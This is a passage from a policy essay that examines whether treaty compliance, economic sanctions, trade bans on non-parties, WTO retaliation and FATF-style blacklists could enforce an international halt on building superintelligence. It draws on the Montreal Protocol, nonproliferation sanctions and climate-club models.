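Now suppose that successful cheating wins a final prize, such as permanent military dominance, after which the loser cannot retaliate. If the prize is worth more than 60, even a patient government that greatly values cooperation gains more by cheating than by complying.

The threat of retaliation may still deter a state from secretly building superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build it could dominate everyone else. If they are right, the others could retaliate afterwards. A secret project would also take months, during which others could withdraw their cooperation or resume their own work. The threat should work well against lesser breaches, such as late chip declarations or delayed inspections, because the states would still have to deal with each other. It is weakest just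 before a violator finishes building superintelligence, when the others have the least time to respond.

### Why states comply with most treaties

The argument so far has assumed that governments cheat when they gain from it. Chayes and Chayes think this describes treaties poorly. Governments negotiate at length and sign only what broadly suits them. Officials then follow the rules as routine, because reconsidering every obligation would take time and political effort. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general, so they offer the tendency to comply as a useful assumption.

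On this view, states that fall short rarely mean to defy the treaty. The wording may be unclear, or the government may lack the means to comply or need more time. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for instance, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricted. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts found that they lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data, which penalties would not have supplied. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value, and put more weight on other ways of improving compliance. Many treaties now have bodies for handling non-compliance, in fields that include trade, finance and disarmament, according to Columbia SIPA's *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*.

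*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replies that compliance is high because most treaties require little. It compares governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise tend to choose agreements that they can keep without enforcement. For example, SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement, let the two superpowers increase their weapons by 50–70%, roughly as they had already planned.

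One argument is that what matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In a model used to support this argument, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat on the agreement grows faster than its benefits. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

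The Washington Naval Treaty, a deep agreement of the 1920s that limited warships, supports their case. Japan broke it systematically and often secretly, and one Japanese ship was 95% heavier than announced. Italy and the United States also built ships over the limits. Downs and colleagues accept that some terms were unclear, but no misunderstanding could explain violations on that scale. American officials knew of or suspected some of Japan's violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

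The regulation of oil tankers is a more encouraging example. From 1954 to 1978, ships discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. Governments then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which port inspectors could check. Officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule made violations easier to detect and more expensive. The MIRI draft applies the same idea by regulating buildings full of chips as well as training runs.

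The missile and arms treaties of the late Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated whole classes of weapons without formal penalties. They suggest such treaties may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet Union was changing so much that its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without them. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to test. They concede that some deep agreements need little enforcement.

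### What the statistics show

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a wider test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and converted the results to a common statistical scale. Mathieu Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus that the pooled analysis covered 53 treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises this work for policymakers.

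Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable intended effects. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to improve results was enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

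The team planned its comparison of enforcement mechanisms in advance, in a published protocol called *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not simply search the data for a striking result. But the evidence on enforcement is thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement clauses, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones. None of the other 28 treaties, which included the security treaties, had them. The finding for fields other than trade and finance therefore depends on two environmental treaties, which may have succeeded for other reasons. The study also excluded agreements between only two countries, which ruled out most of the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow.

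The result on transparency is consistent with the high value of detection in the calculation, because under many transparency clauses governments only have to report on themselves. In the calculation, p is the chance that a cheat is both caught and stopped, and a cheat who is stopped loses the benefits of membership. A report that leads to no response neither stops the cheat nor takes away those benefits.

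### Which view fits a halt

A halt would be an exceptionally deep agreement, because the United States and China would have to give up work that both expect to bring wealth and military strength. The argument by Downs and colleagues is therefore the better guide to whether states would carry out large forbidden training runs. Good compliance with less demanding treaties is weak evidence that states would resist the temptation to do so. A halt would need penalties large enough to offset that temptation, unless governments came to fear superintelligence much more than they do now.

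Chayes and Chayes are more useful on everyday obligations. A country without a capable regulator could easily miss a cluster of 17 powerful chips in a university basement. The MIRI draft bans research that makes training much more efficient, and members could honestly disagree about what counts as "much". If members treated such cases as cheating, f would rise and fewer states would want to join. Members would do better to offer technical help, clarify the rules and reserve heavy penalties for large training runs and deliberate concealment.

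The two kinds of breach also call for different amounts of patience. Chayes and Chayes note that police usually ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, and that even arms treaties survive some violations. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States complained for years and linked the issue to further arms control, but it stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States could wait because the radar didn't threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a system of missile defences. A secret training run could be finished within months, long before that kind of diplomacy produced a result.

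## How often economic sanctions change a government's conduct

Governments often impose economic sanctions when diplomacy has failed and they do not want a war. The Council in the MIRI draft could call for sanctions after a breach, and the calculation in the previous section treated them as a simple penalty, S. In practice, a sanction first damages an economy, and it changes the government's conduct only if several other things then happen.

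Suppose the United States and the European Union ban their banks from lending to a country until it closes a weapons laboratory. Companies there pay more for credit and struggle to buy imports. The people who lose money, whether business owners, generals or voters, press the rulers to close the laboratory. The rulers weigh that pressure against what the laboratory is worth to them. If they close it, the United States and the European Union lift the ban.

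Sanctions can fail in several ways. Banks in other countries may lend to the target instead. An autocrat can shift the losses onto people with no power to object, as the economist Gary Hufbauer argues in his 2014 essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*. In a reply to Hufbauer, Eric Lorber wrote that after Western governments sanctioned Russia over Ukraine that year, President Putin seized property from more liberal oligarchs to make up for his associates' losses, which strengthened the hardliners. Rulers may also value the policy more than anything they lose through sanctions. Russia kept Crimea even though its economy suffered. And if rulers expect the sanctions to continue whatever they do, they gain nothing by conceding.

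### Counting the successes

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador after a coup in 2000, and judged about a third of them successful. Their standard was lenient, since the country imposing the sanctions had to achieve only part of its goal, though the sanctions had to contribute substantially. Economic pain alone did not count as success, nor did satisfying an angry public at home.

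By 2014 Hufbauer had extended the list to 224 episodes (a long case can contain several), and the share of successes was still about a third, though it varied a good deal with the size of the demand.

| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 46 | 23 | 50% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 90 | 29 | 32% |
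| Weakening a country's military | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All goals | 224 | 76 | 34% |

Giving up superintelligence would be a major policy change with military consequences, so the figures near 30% are a better guide than the 50%. Sanctions imposed by the United States alone have also become less successful, working in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 and in 11 of 54 afterwards.

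A success rate of one third may be too high. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the book and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to force, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded. Much of the disagreement is about how much credit sanctions deserve when a government also uses force. Hufbauer notes that sanctions against adversaries achieved some success only 18% of the time, and that most of those cases also involved military force or the threat of it. Pape's count is the better guide to what sanctions can do alone, but the one-third figure is a closer comparison for a treaty like the MIRI draft, which also permits force.

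Both counts rely mainly on sanctions that governments imposed. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, aimed to record threats as systematically as imposed sanctions. They searched news archives, wrote a summary of each candidate case and had coders score it. They found 1,412 cases in which one or more governments demanded a change of policy and threatened or imposed sanctions to get it. In 567 of these cases, no sanctions followed.

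The success rate in their data is 27% or 56%, depending on how success is defined. The lower figure counts a case as a success only if the target gave in at least partly, and counts every case with no known outcome as a failure. The higher figure also counts negotiated settlements, in which the country making the demand usually gave something up too, and excludes the 388 cases that were unresolved or unclear. Nearly half of the 1,412 cases were purely trade disputes, over demands such as removing a tariff. A high success rate in such disputes is weak evidence that sanctions would make a government abandon a technology it considers decisive.

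Morgan and colleagues found 576 successes under the broader definition, 262 of them before anyone imposed sanctions. A study limited to imposed sanctions would miss these. According to the project's website, TIES, such early successes should be common, because a government that can see that sanctions would force it to back down does better to back down at the threat and avoid the cost. Sanctions therefore tend to fall on governments that have already decided to endure them.

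### The nuclear programmes that never began

The data on threats still miss any case where sanctions succeed because a government expects them and never starts the conduct that would provoke them, since nobody then needs to make a specific threat. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for this effect in the history of nuclear weapons, using statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

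American sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes already under way. In his 2018 book, Nicholas Miller counted three successes in 22 cases, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews with Miller's reply. The failures include South Africa and North Korea. But nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

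Miller's explanation is that the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring penalties for countries that broke certain nuclear rules and American governments began to apply them regularly. A government that relied on the United States for trade, aid or troops now had a great deal to lose by starting a nuclear weapons programme, and Miller finds that such governments mostly stopped doing so. The governments that still started programmes were insulated from American pressure, so the sanctions that followed usually failed. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the roundtable, compares this to traffic law, where you can't learn much about whether fines work by counting speeding tickets, because the drivers deterred by fines don't get tickets.

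On this account, sanctions can stop a programme already under way if its government underestimated them. It may have thought sanctions unlikely, or expected them only from the United States and then faced them from many countries. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, both began work on a bomb before Congress acted.

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. The government arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, one of the two materials used in nuclear bombs. American officials warned that this would endanger the alliance and loans for power stations, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Hufbauer counts this as a case where the threat alone was enough.

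Taiwan's compliance was less complete. It depended on the United States for arms and trade, and under pressure in the late 1970s it agreed to stop its plutonium work. Its scientists later resumed some of that work in secret. The programme ended in 1988, after a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States and American officials demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, suggests that Taiwan may have believed the earlier threats but carried on because it hoped to keep the work hidden or feared that Washington would abandon it regardless. Under either explanation, threats would be less effective without inspections or a good informant.

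Pakistan fits the theory least well. Miller's doctoral thesis cites Pakistan and Taiwan as evidence that a credible threat can halt a programme when a dependent government has underestimated the risk of sanctions. But Fuhrmann lists the sanctions of 1977–78 among the failures, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The threat became much weaker after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. American governments then gave Pakistan military aid while its nuclear work continued. Andrew Coe points out in the roundtable that offers of rewards failed for a similar reason, since Pakistan expected to get them whether or not it stopped.

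Jayita Sarkar, also writing in the roundtable, sees Pakistan as part of a pattern of exceptions. The Carter administration, for instance, used waivers to keep sending nuclear fuel to India despite a 1978 law against it. Sarkar doubts that a policy with so many exceptions deterred as much as Miller thinks. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, reviewed American pressure on South Korea, Pakistan and others and concluded that optimism about Washington's ability to dissuade them was misplaced.

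Other changes in the same decade make the effect hard to isolate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and a group of supplier countries began to restrict nuclear exports a few years later. Miller's statistics therefore support the theory but do not show how much of the decline sanctions caused. The South Korean case is stronger evidence, because the government reversed course soon after a specific threat to things it badly needed. Coe adds that the Soviet Union also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the United States could not have done it without Soviet cooperation. An American threat is more effective when the other great power will not help the target.

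### How long sanctions take

Successful cases in the study by Hufbauer and colleagues lasted 4.4 years on average, and failures lasted 8.4. Where the goal was to weaken a country's military, successes took 6.2 years. In the data of Morgan and colleagues, the average is 2.4 years, and about half of the cases with a known end finished within a year. But those figures include trade disputes, threats that nobody carried out and sanctions that failed, and they leave out cases still running, so they don't show that half of all governments give in within a year.

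The link between speed and success partly reflects which governments are willing to give in. Friends of the country imposing sanctions tend to settle quickly because they have more to lose from a long quarrel. A determined opponent holds out while it finds new suppliers and allies. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that governments should impose heavy sanctions at once instead of tightening them gradually. Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average, against 1.6% for failures. When the demand was for a major policy change that didn't fit the study's other categories, the figures were 5.5% and 0.7%.

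Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who also replied to Hufbauer, is more sympathetic to slow escalation. He thinks threatening a sanction is often more powerful than imposing it, so a government that imposes every sanction it has on the first day has nothing left to threaten. The two views are easier to reconcile if the sender announces severe penalties before a violation and applies them promptly afterwards. Congress did something close to this in the 1970s, although presidents kept enough discretion to excuse Pakistan.

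### Third countries and coalitions

Sanctions make a target willing to pay more for restricted goods, which raises the profit for anyone who will sell them. Bryan Early, who also responded to Hufbauer, studied nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. He looked for third countries that greatly increased their trade with the target after the sanctions began. One such country made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. It also made the United States 7% more likely to give up.

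Many of these countries were friends of the United States. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Spain all traded with Cuba, and the United Arab Emirates traded with Iran. Early found that America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to undercut its sanctions through trade. Aid to the target can also undercut sanctions. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, and less than six when none did.

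The evidence is mixed on whether sanctions work better when more countries impose them. Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time and sanctions by one country 31%, using the strict definition of success. Hufbauer and colleagues found no difference on average, because governments often weaken the measures to get others to agree. But when the goal was ambitious, as it would be for a halt, they found much more cooperation in successes than in failures.

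A coalition's organisation may matter more than its size. Drezner found that coalitions did better when an international institution backed them, because the target was less likely to expect them to fall apart. Early and Robert Spice examined 164 sanctions episodes and found that the European Union and the Arab League were very effective at keeping their own members from undercutting sanctions. Early argues that large bodies such as the United Nations lack the means to watch so many members or to compensate those that lose trade. A treaty with 150 members could have the same weakness. A smaller group of members that supply what a violator most needs would probably enforce sanctions better.

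### Sanctions against a secret AI project

Sanctions are too slow to stop a large training run after it has started. Governments had about six weeks to act in the earlier example. In Gan's model, a secret project needed only 12 months to catch up even at the start of the pause, and successful sanctions typically take several times that long.

Governments can impose sanctions quickly, but getting the target to concede is hard. The United Nations placed a nearly total embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Hufbauer and colleagues describe the embargo's coverage as unprecedented, and they leave it out of their averages as an extreme outlier because it cost Iraq so much. Iraq was still in Kuwait when the war to expel it began more than five months later. A government that expected to control a superintelligence within five months would have an even stronger reason to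 hold out.

Sanctions are more likely to work against violations that develop slowly. A country that wanted to escape a halt might first build its own chip factory, which takes years, or expel inspectors and gather chips from abroad. Other members could apply pressure during that time, but this would help only if they treated the preparations as a serious breach rather than waiting for the training run.

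Most governments, though, have no project to build superintelligence. Their case would resemble that of the nuclear programmes that never began, because a threat would only have to keep them from starting one. Several of those best placed to start also depend heavily on the United States, China or both. Those two countries are the largest export markets for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan and South Korea also host American troops, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. The United Arab Emirates hosts American forces and needs American chips for the very large data centres it is building. These states are highly vulnerable in Miller's terms, and few of them could complete a large project without foreign suppliers.

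If Washington and Beijing enforced a halt together, a sanctioned government would have trouble finding another major power to replace what it lost. During the Cold War, Cuba could turn to the Soviet Union when the United States cut it off. South Korea could not make up for losing China and the United States, its two largest customers, by selling more to Russia. This advantage would disappear if the two powers fell out, because each might then protect its own friends. It would also weaken if either power decided it needed the government's help with something else, as the United States did with Pakistan.

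Other countries would be harder to deter. The European Union is large enough to retaliate against American or Chinese sanctions. India also has a large economy, and the sanctions that followed its nuclear tests in 1998 were half-hearted. Congress soon changed the law to protect American farm exports to India and Pakistan. North Korea and Russia already live under heavy sanctions and have less to lose. They also have far fewer AI chips, so the controls on chips would matter more for them than further limits on ordinary trade.

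The United States and China themselves are more like the countries that were sanctioned after they had started nuclear programmes, because their companies are already working towards more capable AI. They are also unlike the usual targets of sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues found that in the typical case, the sanctioning country's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's, and they warn against expecting much from sanctions on very large, stable, hostile and autocratic states. That description fits China from an American point of view. In 2014, Drezner was more hopeful about autocracies whose leaders answer to a powerful civilian elite, and he gave China as an example. Xi has since concentrated far more power in his own hands, so there is less reason for that hope today.

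Superintelligence also differs from the bomb in that a government might expect it to end its dependence on trading partners. A nuclear-armed South Korea would still have needed export markets and foreign oil. If a government did expect that independence, the threat of sanctions would have to rest on the harm they could do before the project finished. This could still be a strong deterrent for a country that must import its chips, since the treaty's parties could cut off supplies as soon as they saw the project begin.

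A government also has to know roughly what it would lose. Drezner, who teaches at Tufts University, argues that the threat of sanctions failed to deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022 partly because the United States had to keep it vague. If American officials had said they would freeze the Russian central bank's assets, Russia could have moved the assets first. Financial penalties under a halt would have the same problem. It would be less serious for trade penalties, because a country cannot move its export markets out of reach, although it could stockpile chips in advance.

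The threat of sanctions deters a government only if it can avoid them by holding back. Miller made this argument in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS. He warned that the United States had weakened its own threats by punishing governments, including Libya's and Iran's, that had limited their weapons programmes. He recommended, among other things, putting the nuclear bargain ahead of other disputes with the same country. The parties to a halt would face the same choice whenever they quarrelled with a compliant member over tariffs or human rights. If they cut off its chip supply over such a dispute, it would have less to lose by starting a forbidden project.

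## Trade bans, retaliation and blacklists written into treaties

Governments usually decide on sanctions after a dispute has begun, so a country thinking of breaking the rules has to guess what the penalty will be. Treaty members can make this more predictable by agreeing on penalties beforehand, when nobody knows who will face them. They might promise not to trade with countries that stay out of the treaty, or let an injured member retaliate up to a fixed amount. Environmental, trade and financial bodies have used such rules for decades.

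### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar gases, which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and sold them to customers of factories that had closed elsewhere. The treaty blocks those sales by restricting trade with non-parties. *Article 4*, in the current text from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs and ban imports of those products from non-parties, and to give no new subsidies or credit for exporting CFC-making equipment to them. Members may exempt a country that never signs if it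 meets the treaty's limits and submits data to prove it.

The ozone treaty gave poorer countries more time and money. Those that used little CFC per person had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, while rich countries had to stop by 1996. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid the poorer countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had put in $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), an economist's comparison of the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. India planned to make more CFCs and at first resisted joining, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts. It joined in 1992, once the Fund existed.

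The ban also made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose each of ten equal countries gains 1 from trading the restricted goods with each of the others, and joining costs 4. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If six of the other nine have joined, a country gets 6 − 4 = 2 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it stays out. If seven have joined, it gets 3 by joining and 2 by staying out, so it joins, and the remaining countries follow. A fund that paid the whole cost of joining would lower this tipping point from seven to five. Below five, the ban discourages joining, because members lose more trade than outsiders do. To prevent this, the negotiators delayed the start of the treaty until countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

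Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. Barrett points out that members never had to impose the ban, because other countries believed they would. The threat was credible because the ban would benefit members by keeping CFC production from moving abroad. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* credits similar feedback for the success of the rules on oil tankers, which now cover over 99% of the oil shipped.

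A halt on superintelligence would lack some of the conditions that helped the ozone treaty. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. AI companies could keep selling existing models under a halt, but they would have nothing to sell in place of superintelligence.

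A ban on trade with outsiders does not deal with members that fall short. In 1995, during an economic collapse, Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its CFC exports and made aid depend on its progress. Foreign donors then paid to close its factories, and Russian production ended in 2000, almost five years late. Russia might have closed the factories eventually without the trade limits, but it could hardly have closed them by then without the money.

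China's breach was illegal under its own laws, and nobody reported it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Campaigners found Chinese foam makers who admitted they used it because it was cheap. In 2019 scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Fund had already paid China to close its CFC factories. China raided workshops and improved its monitoring, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to their earlier level.

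Embarrassment and Chinese policing were enough to curb the illegal CFC-11 emissions, without any trade penalty. But it took about six years to notice the emissions and another year to locate most of them. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but if a forbidden training run takes months, a halt would fail because the run would finish before anyone detected it.

### Chemical weapons and the states that stayed out

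The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, includes a similar ban. Members may not supply non-parties with nerve agents, mustard gas or their closest ingredients. Since 2000 they have also refused to trade with non-parties in a second group of chemicals that have some ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink.

The prospect of this second ban helped bring in the United States. American chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them about $600 million a year in exports, and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so five days before the treaty took effect. Nearly every country has now joined.

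The few countries that stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention had military reasons. Egypt has refused to join while Israel keeps nuclear weapons, Israel has signed the treaty but never ratified it, and North Korea has done neither. These governments think the military stakes matter far more than losing some chemical imports. Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it for gassing civilians, and it later used chemical weapons again. The trade ban therefore worked better on countries whose companies wanted to sell chemicals than on countries that valued the weapons.

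### Tariffs on countries outside a climate club

CFCs were a small part of world trade. For a problem as large as climate change, a ban on a few goods may not outweigh the cost of joining. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus tested a broader penalty, a tariff on everything club members import from non-members. Club members would have to put a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits.

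Without a penalty, countries leave emissions cuts to others, because most of the benefit of their own cuts goes abroad. Nordhaus calculated that countries acting separately would set a carbon price of about 12% of the level that is best for the world. Voluntary alliances hardly help. In his simplest model, with ten identical countries, the only stable result is five pairs, because a country in any larger group gains by leaving while still benefiting from the others' cuts.

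The tariff changes whether a country gains by joining. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to join the other rich countries. With no tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off, partly from avoiding the tariff and partly from collecting tariffs on countries still outside.

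Nordhaus then ran a model of 15 regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined when the tariff was zero.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | How many of the 15 regions join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All, with a tariff of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | 9 with a tariff of 1%; all with 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 with a tariff of 2%; 13 with 6% |
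| $100 | 72% | About 4 with a tariff of 9%; still not all with 10% |

The penalty fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of staying out does not. Most regions then prefer to pay the tariff. As they leave, the club buys less of what outsiders sell, so the tariff hurts outsiders less and even more regions stay out.

These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but warned that tying climate policy to trade could damage a system that took decades to build. Barrett was more doubtful, arguing that more severe threats tend to be less credible, and that a blunt tariff used to enforce terms others consider unfair could start a trade war. No group of countries has tried using penalty tariffs to enforce a climate agreement. The Climate Club that the G7 countries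 launched in 2022 has none, and the European Union's carbon border charge applies only to the emissions from making certain goods. Nordhaus found that charges of this kind do little to make countries join.

A club could require less of reluctant countries. In a later model, from *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024), the United States and the European Union set a high carbon price, and every other country must match a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. Worldwide emissions cuts in the model are four and a half times as large as they would be if countries acted separately. A treaty to halt superintelligence could copy this in part by requiring a country with few AI chips only to register them and report sales, but it could not let that country do even a fraction of the forbidden work.

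Partial participation is also worth less in a halt than in a climate agreement. Emissions cuts by 13 of 15 regions would still help the climate, but if the same 13 stopped work on superintelligence, one of the other two could still build it. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model and noted that they would raise a different set of problems.

### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

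A penalty for members works poorly if the offender has to impose it on itself. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30% of it. Barrett explains that this had no effect because a country could demand a generous limit before agreeing to take part in the next period, or miss its target again and postpone the required cuts.

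The World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves punishment to the injured country. A member that thinks another has broken the rules must first try to settle the dispute through talks. If that fails, a panel of trade experts hears the case, and either side can appeal. If the accused member loses, it gets a reasonable time to change its policy, usually no more than 15 months. If it still hasn't complied by then, the winner may ask for permission to raise tariffs on it or withdraw other benefits.

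If the two sides disagree about the amount, arbitrators set it. They generally estimate how much more the winner would have exported each year if the loser had complied on time, and that figure is the limit on the winner's retaliation. The arbitrators don't count losses from before the deadline or add anything as punishment.

The dispute over American steel is an example of the threat succeeding, under a related rule for emergency tariffs. In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The European Union and other countries complained, and won both before the panel and on appeal. The European Union had prepared tariffs on American goods to take effect in December 2003. Barrett notes that the targets included citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the presidential election the following year. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs days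 before the European ones were due, so the European Union never imposed them. American steelmakers had still been protected for about 20 months, for which the United States paid no compensation. Barrett suspects that this delay is one reason governments break the rules.

Trade lawyers who have counted the cases generally find that losing governments eventually comply with about 80–90% of WTO rulings. Members have brought more than 600 disputes, and only a small fraction have ended in authorised retaliation. But most disputes concern a single product or tax, which a government can usually give up without much loss.

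A government that values a policy more than the trade it would lose can keep the policy and accept the retaliation. In 1999 the United States won the right to retaliate against $116.8 million a year of European goods because the European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Union put up with the tariffs and kept the ban. It later ended the dispute by offering to import more American beef from untreated cattle.

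Small countries gain little from a right to retaliate. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda, which has fewer than 100,000 people, to retaliate by $21 million a year because the United States had shut out Antiguan online casinos. Tariffs on American goods would have raised prices in Antigua and gone unnoticed in the United States, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights and patents instead. Antigua has never used this right, and the United States has not complied. Ecuador likewise won the right to retaliate by $201.6 million a year over European rules on bananas, and never used it.

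The appeals stage has since broken down. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot sit, which leaves the ruling without legal force. The European Union, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. One powerful member therefore disabled the enforcement system without leaving the organisation. A treaty to halt superintelligence could avoid this by letting judges stay on until the members agree on replacements.

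### Lists of countries with weak controls

Some treaty bodies name the countries that fail to meet their obligations and leave other countries to act against them. Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a standing committee can recommend that all members stop trading protected wildlife with a country that has inadequate laws or fails to report its trade. In March 2023 the treaty's secretariat announced such a suspension against Mexico because Mexico had no adequate plan to keep illegal fishing nets away from the vaquita, a porpoise species with about ten animals left. Mexican exporters of crocodile leather and cactuses stood to lose their foreign customers. The government produced a better plan, and the suspension ended within weeks.

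Mexico responded quickly because it had a legal trade to lose. But it delivered a document, and the suspension could not affect the smugglers who pay for the illegal fishing. Each member also has to carry out the committee's recommendation itself.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), where Wagman worked before she proposed her AI pact, has more influence because banks use its lists. No treaty obliges countries to follow its standards on money laundering and terrorist financing. Teams of experts review each country about once a decade. A country that has serious weaknesses but promises to fix them goes on a "grey list" for closer monitoring, and one that does not cooperate can go on a "black list".

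FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories on the grey list in June. At the end of October, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026) and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). The black list still contains Iran, North Korea and Burma. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply extra checks to dealings with Burma.

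The FATF's grey list carries no formal penalty, but Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks treat a listing as a sign of risk and move money elsewhere. This costs the listed country enough that it becomes more likely to pass the laws the FATF wants, such as a ban on financing terrorism. According to UCLA's summary of Morse's later book, local banks press their own government for reform when foreign banks lend them less.

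The size of the damage is uncertain. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) compared 89 mostly developing countries between 2000 and 2017. After allowing for other influences, they estimated that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its national income on average. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly national income. Their figure is lower partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the review.

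Other statistical work finds no damage from listing to bank lending or investment. Banks can consult many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so they may learn little from a country's listing. The threat of listing could still work if finance ministers believe in it. But a government that fears only for its reputation may pass the required laws and then not enforce them.

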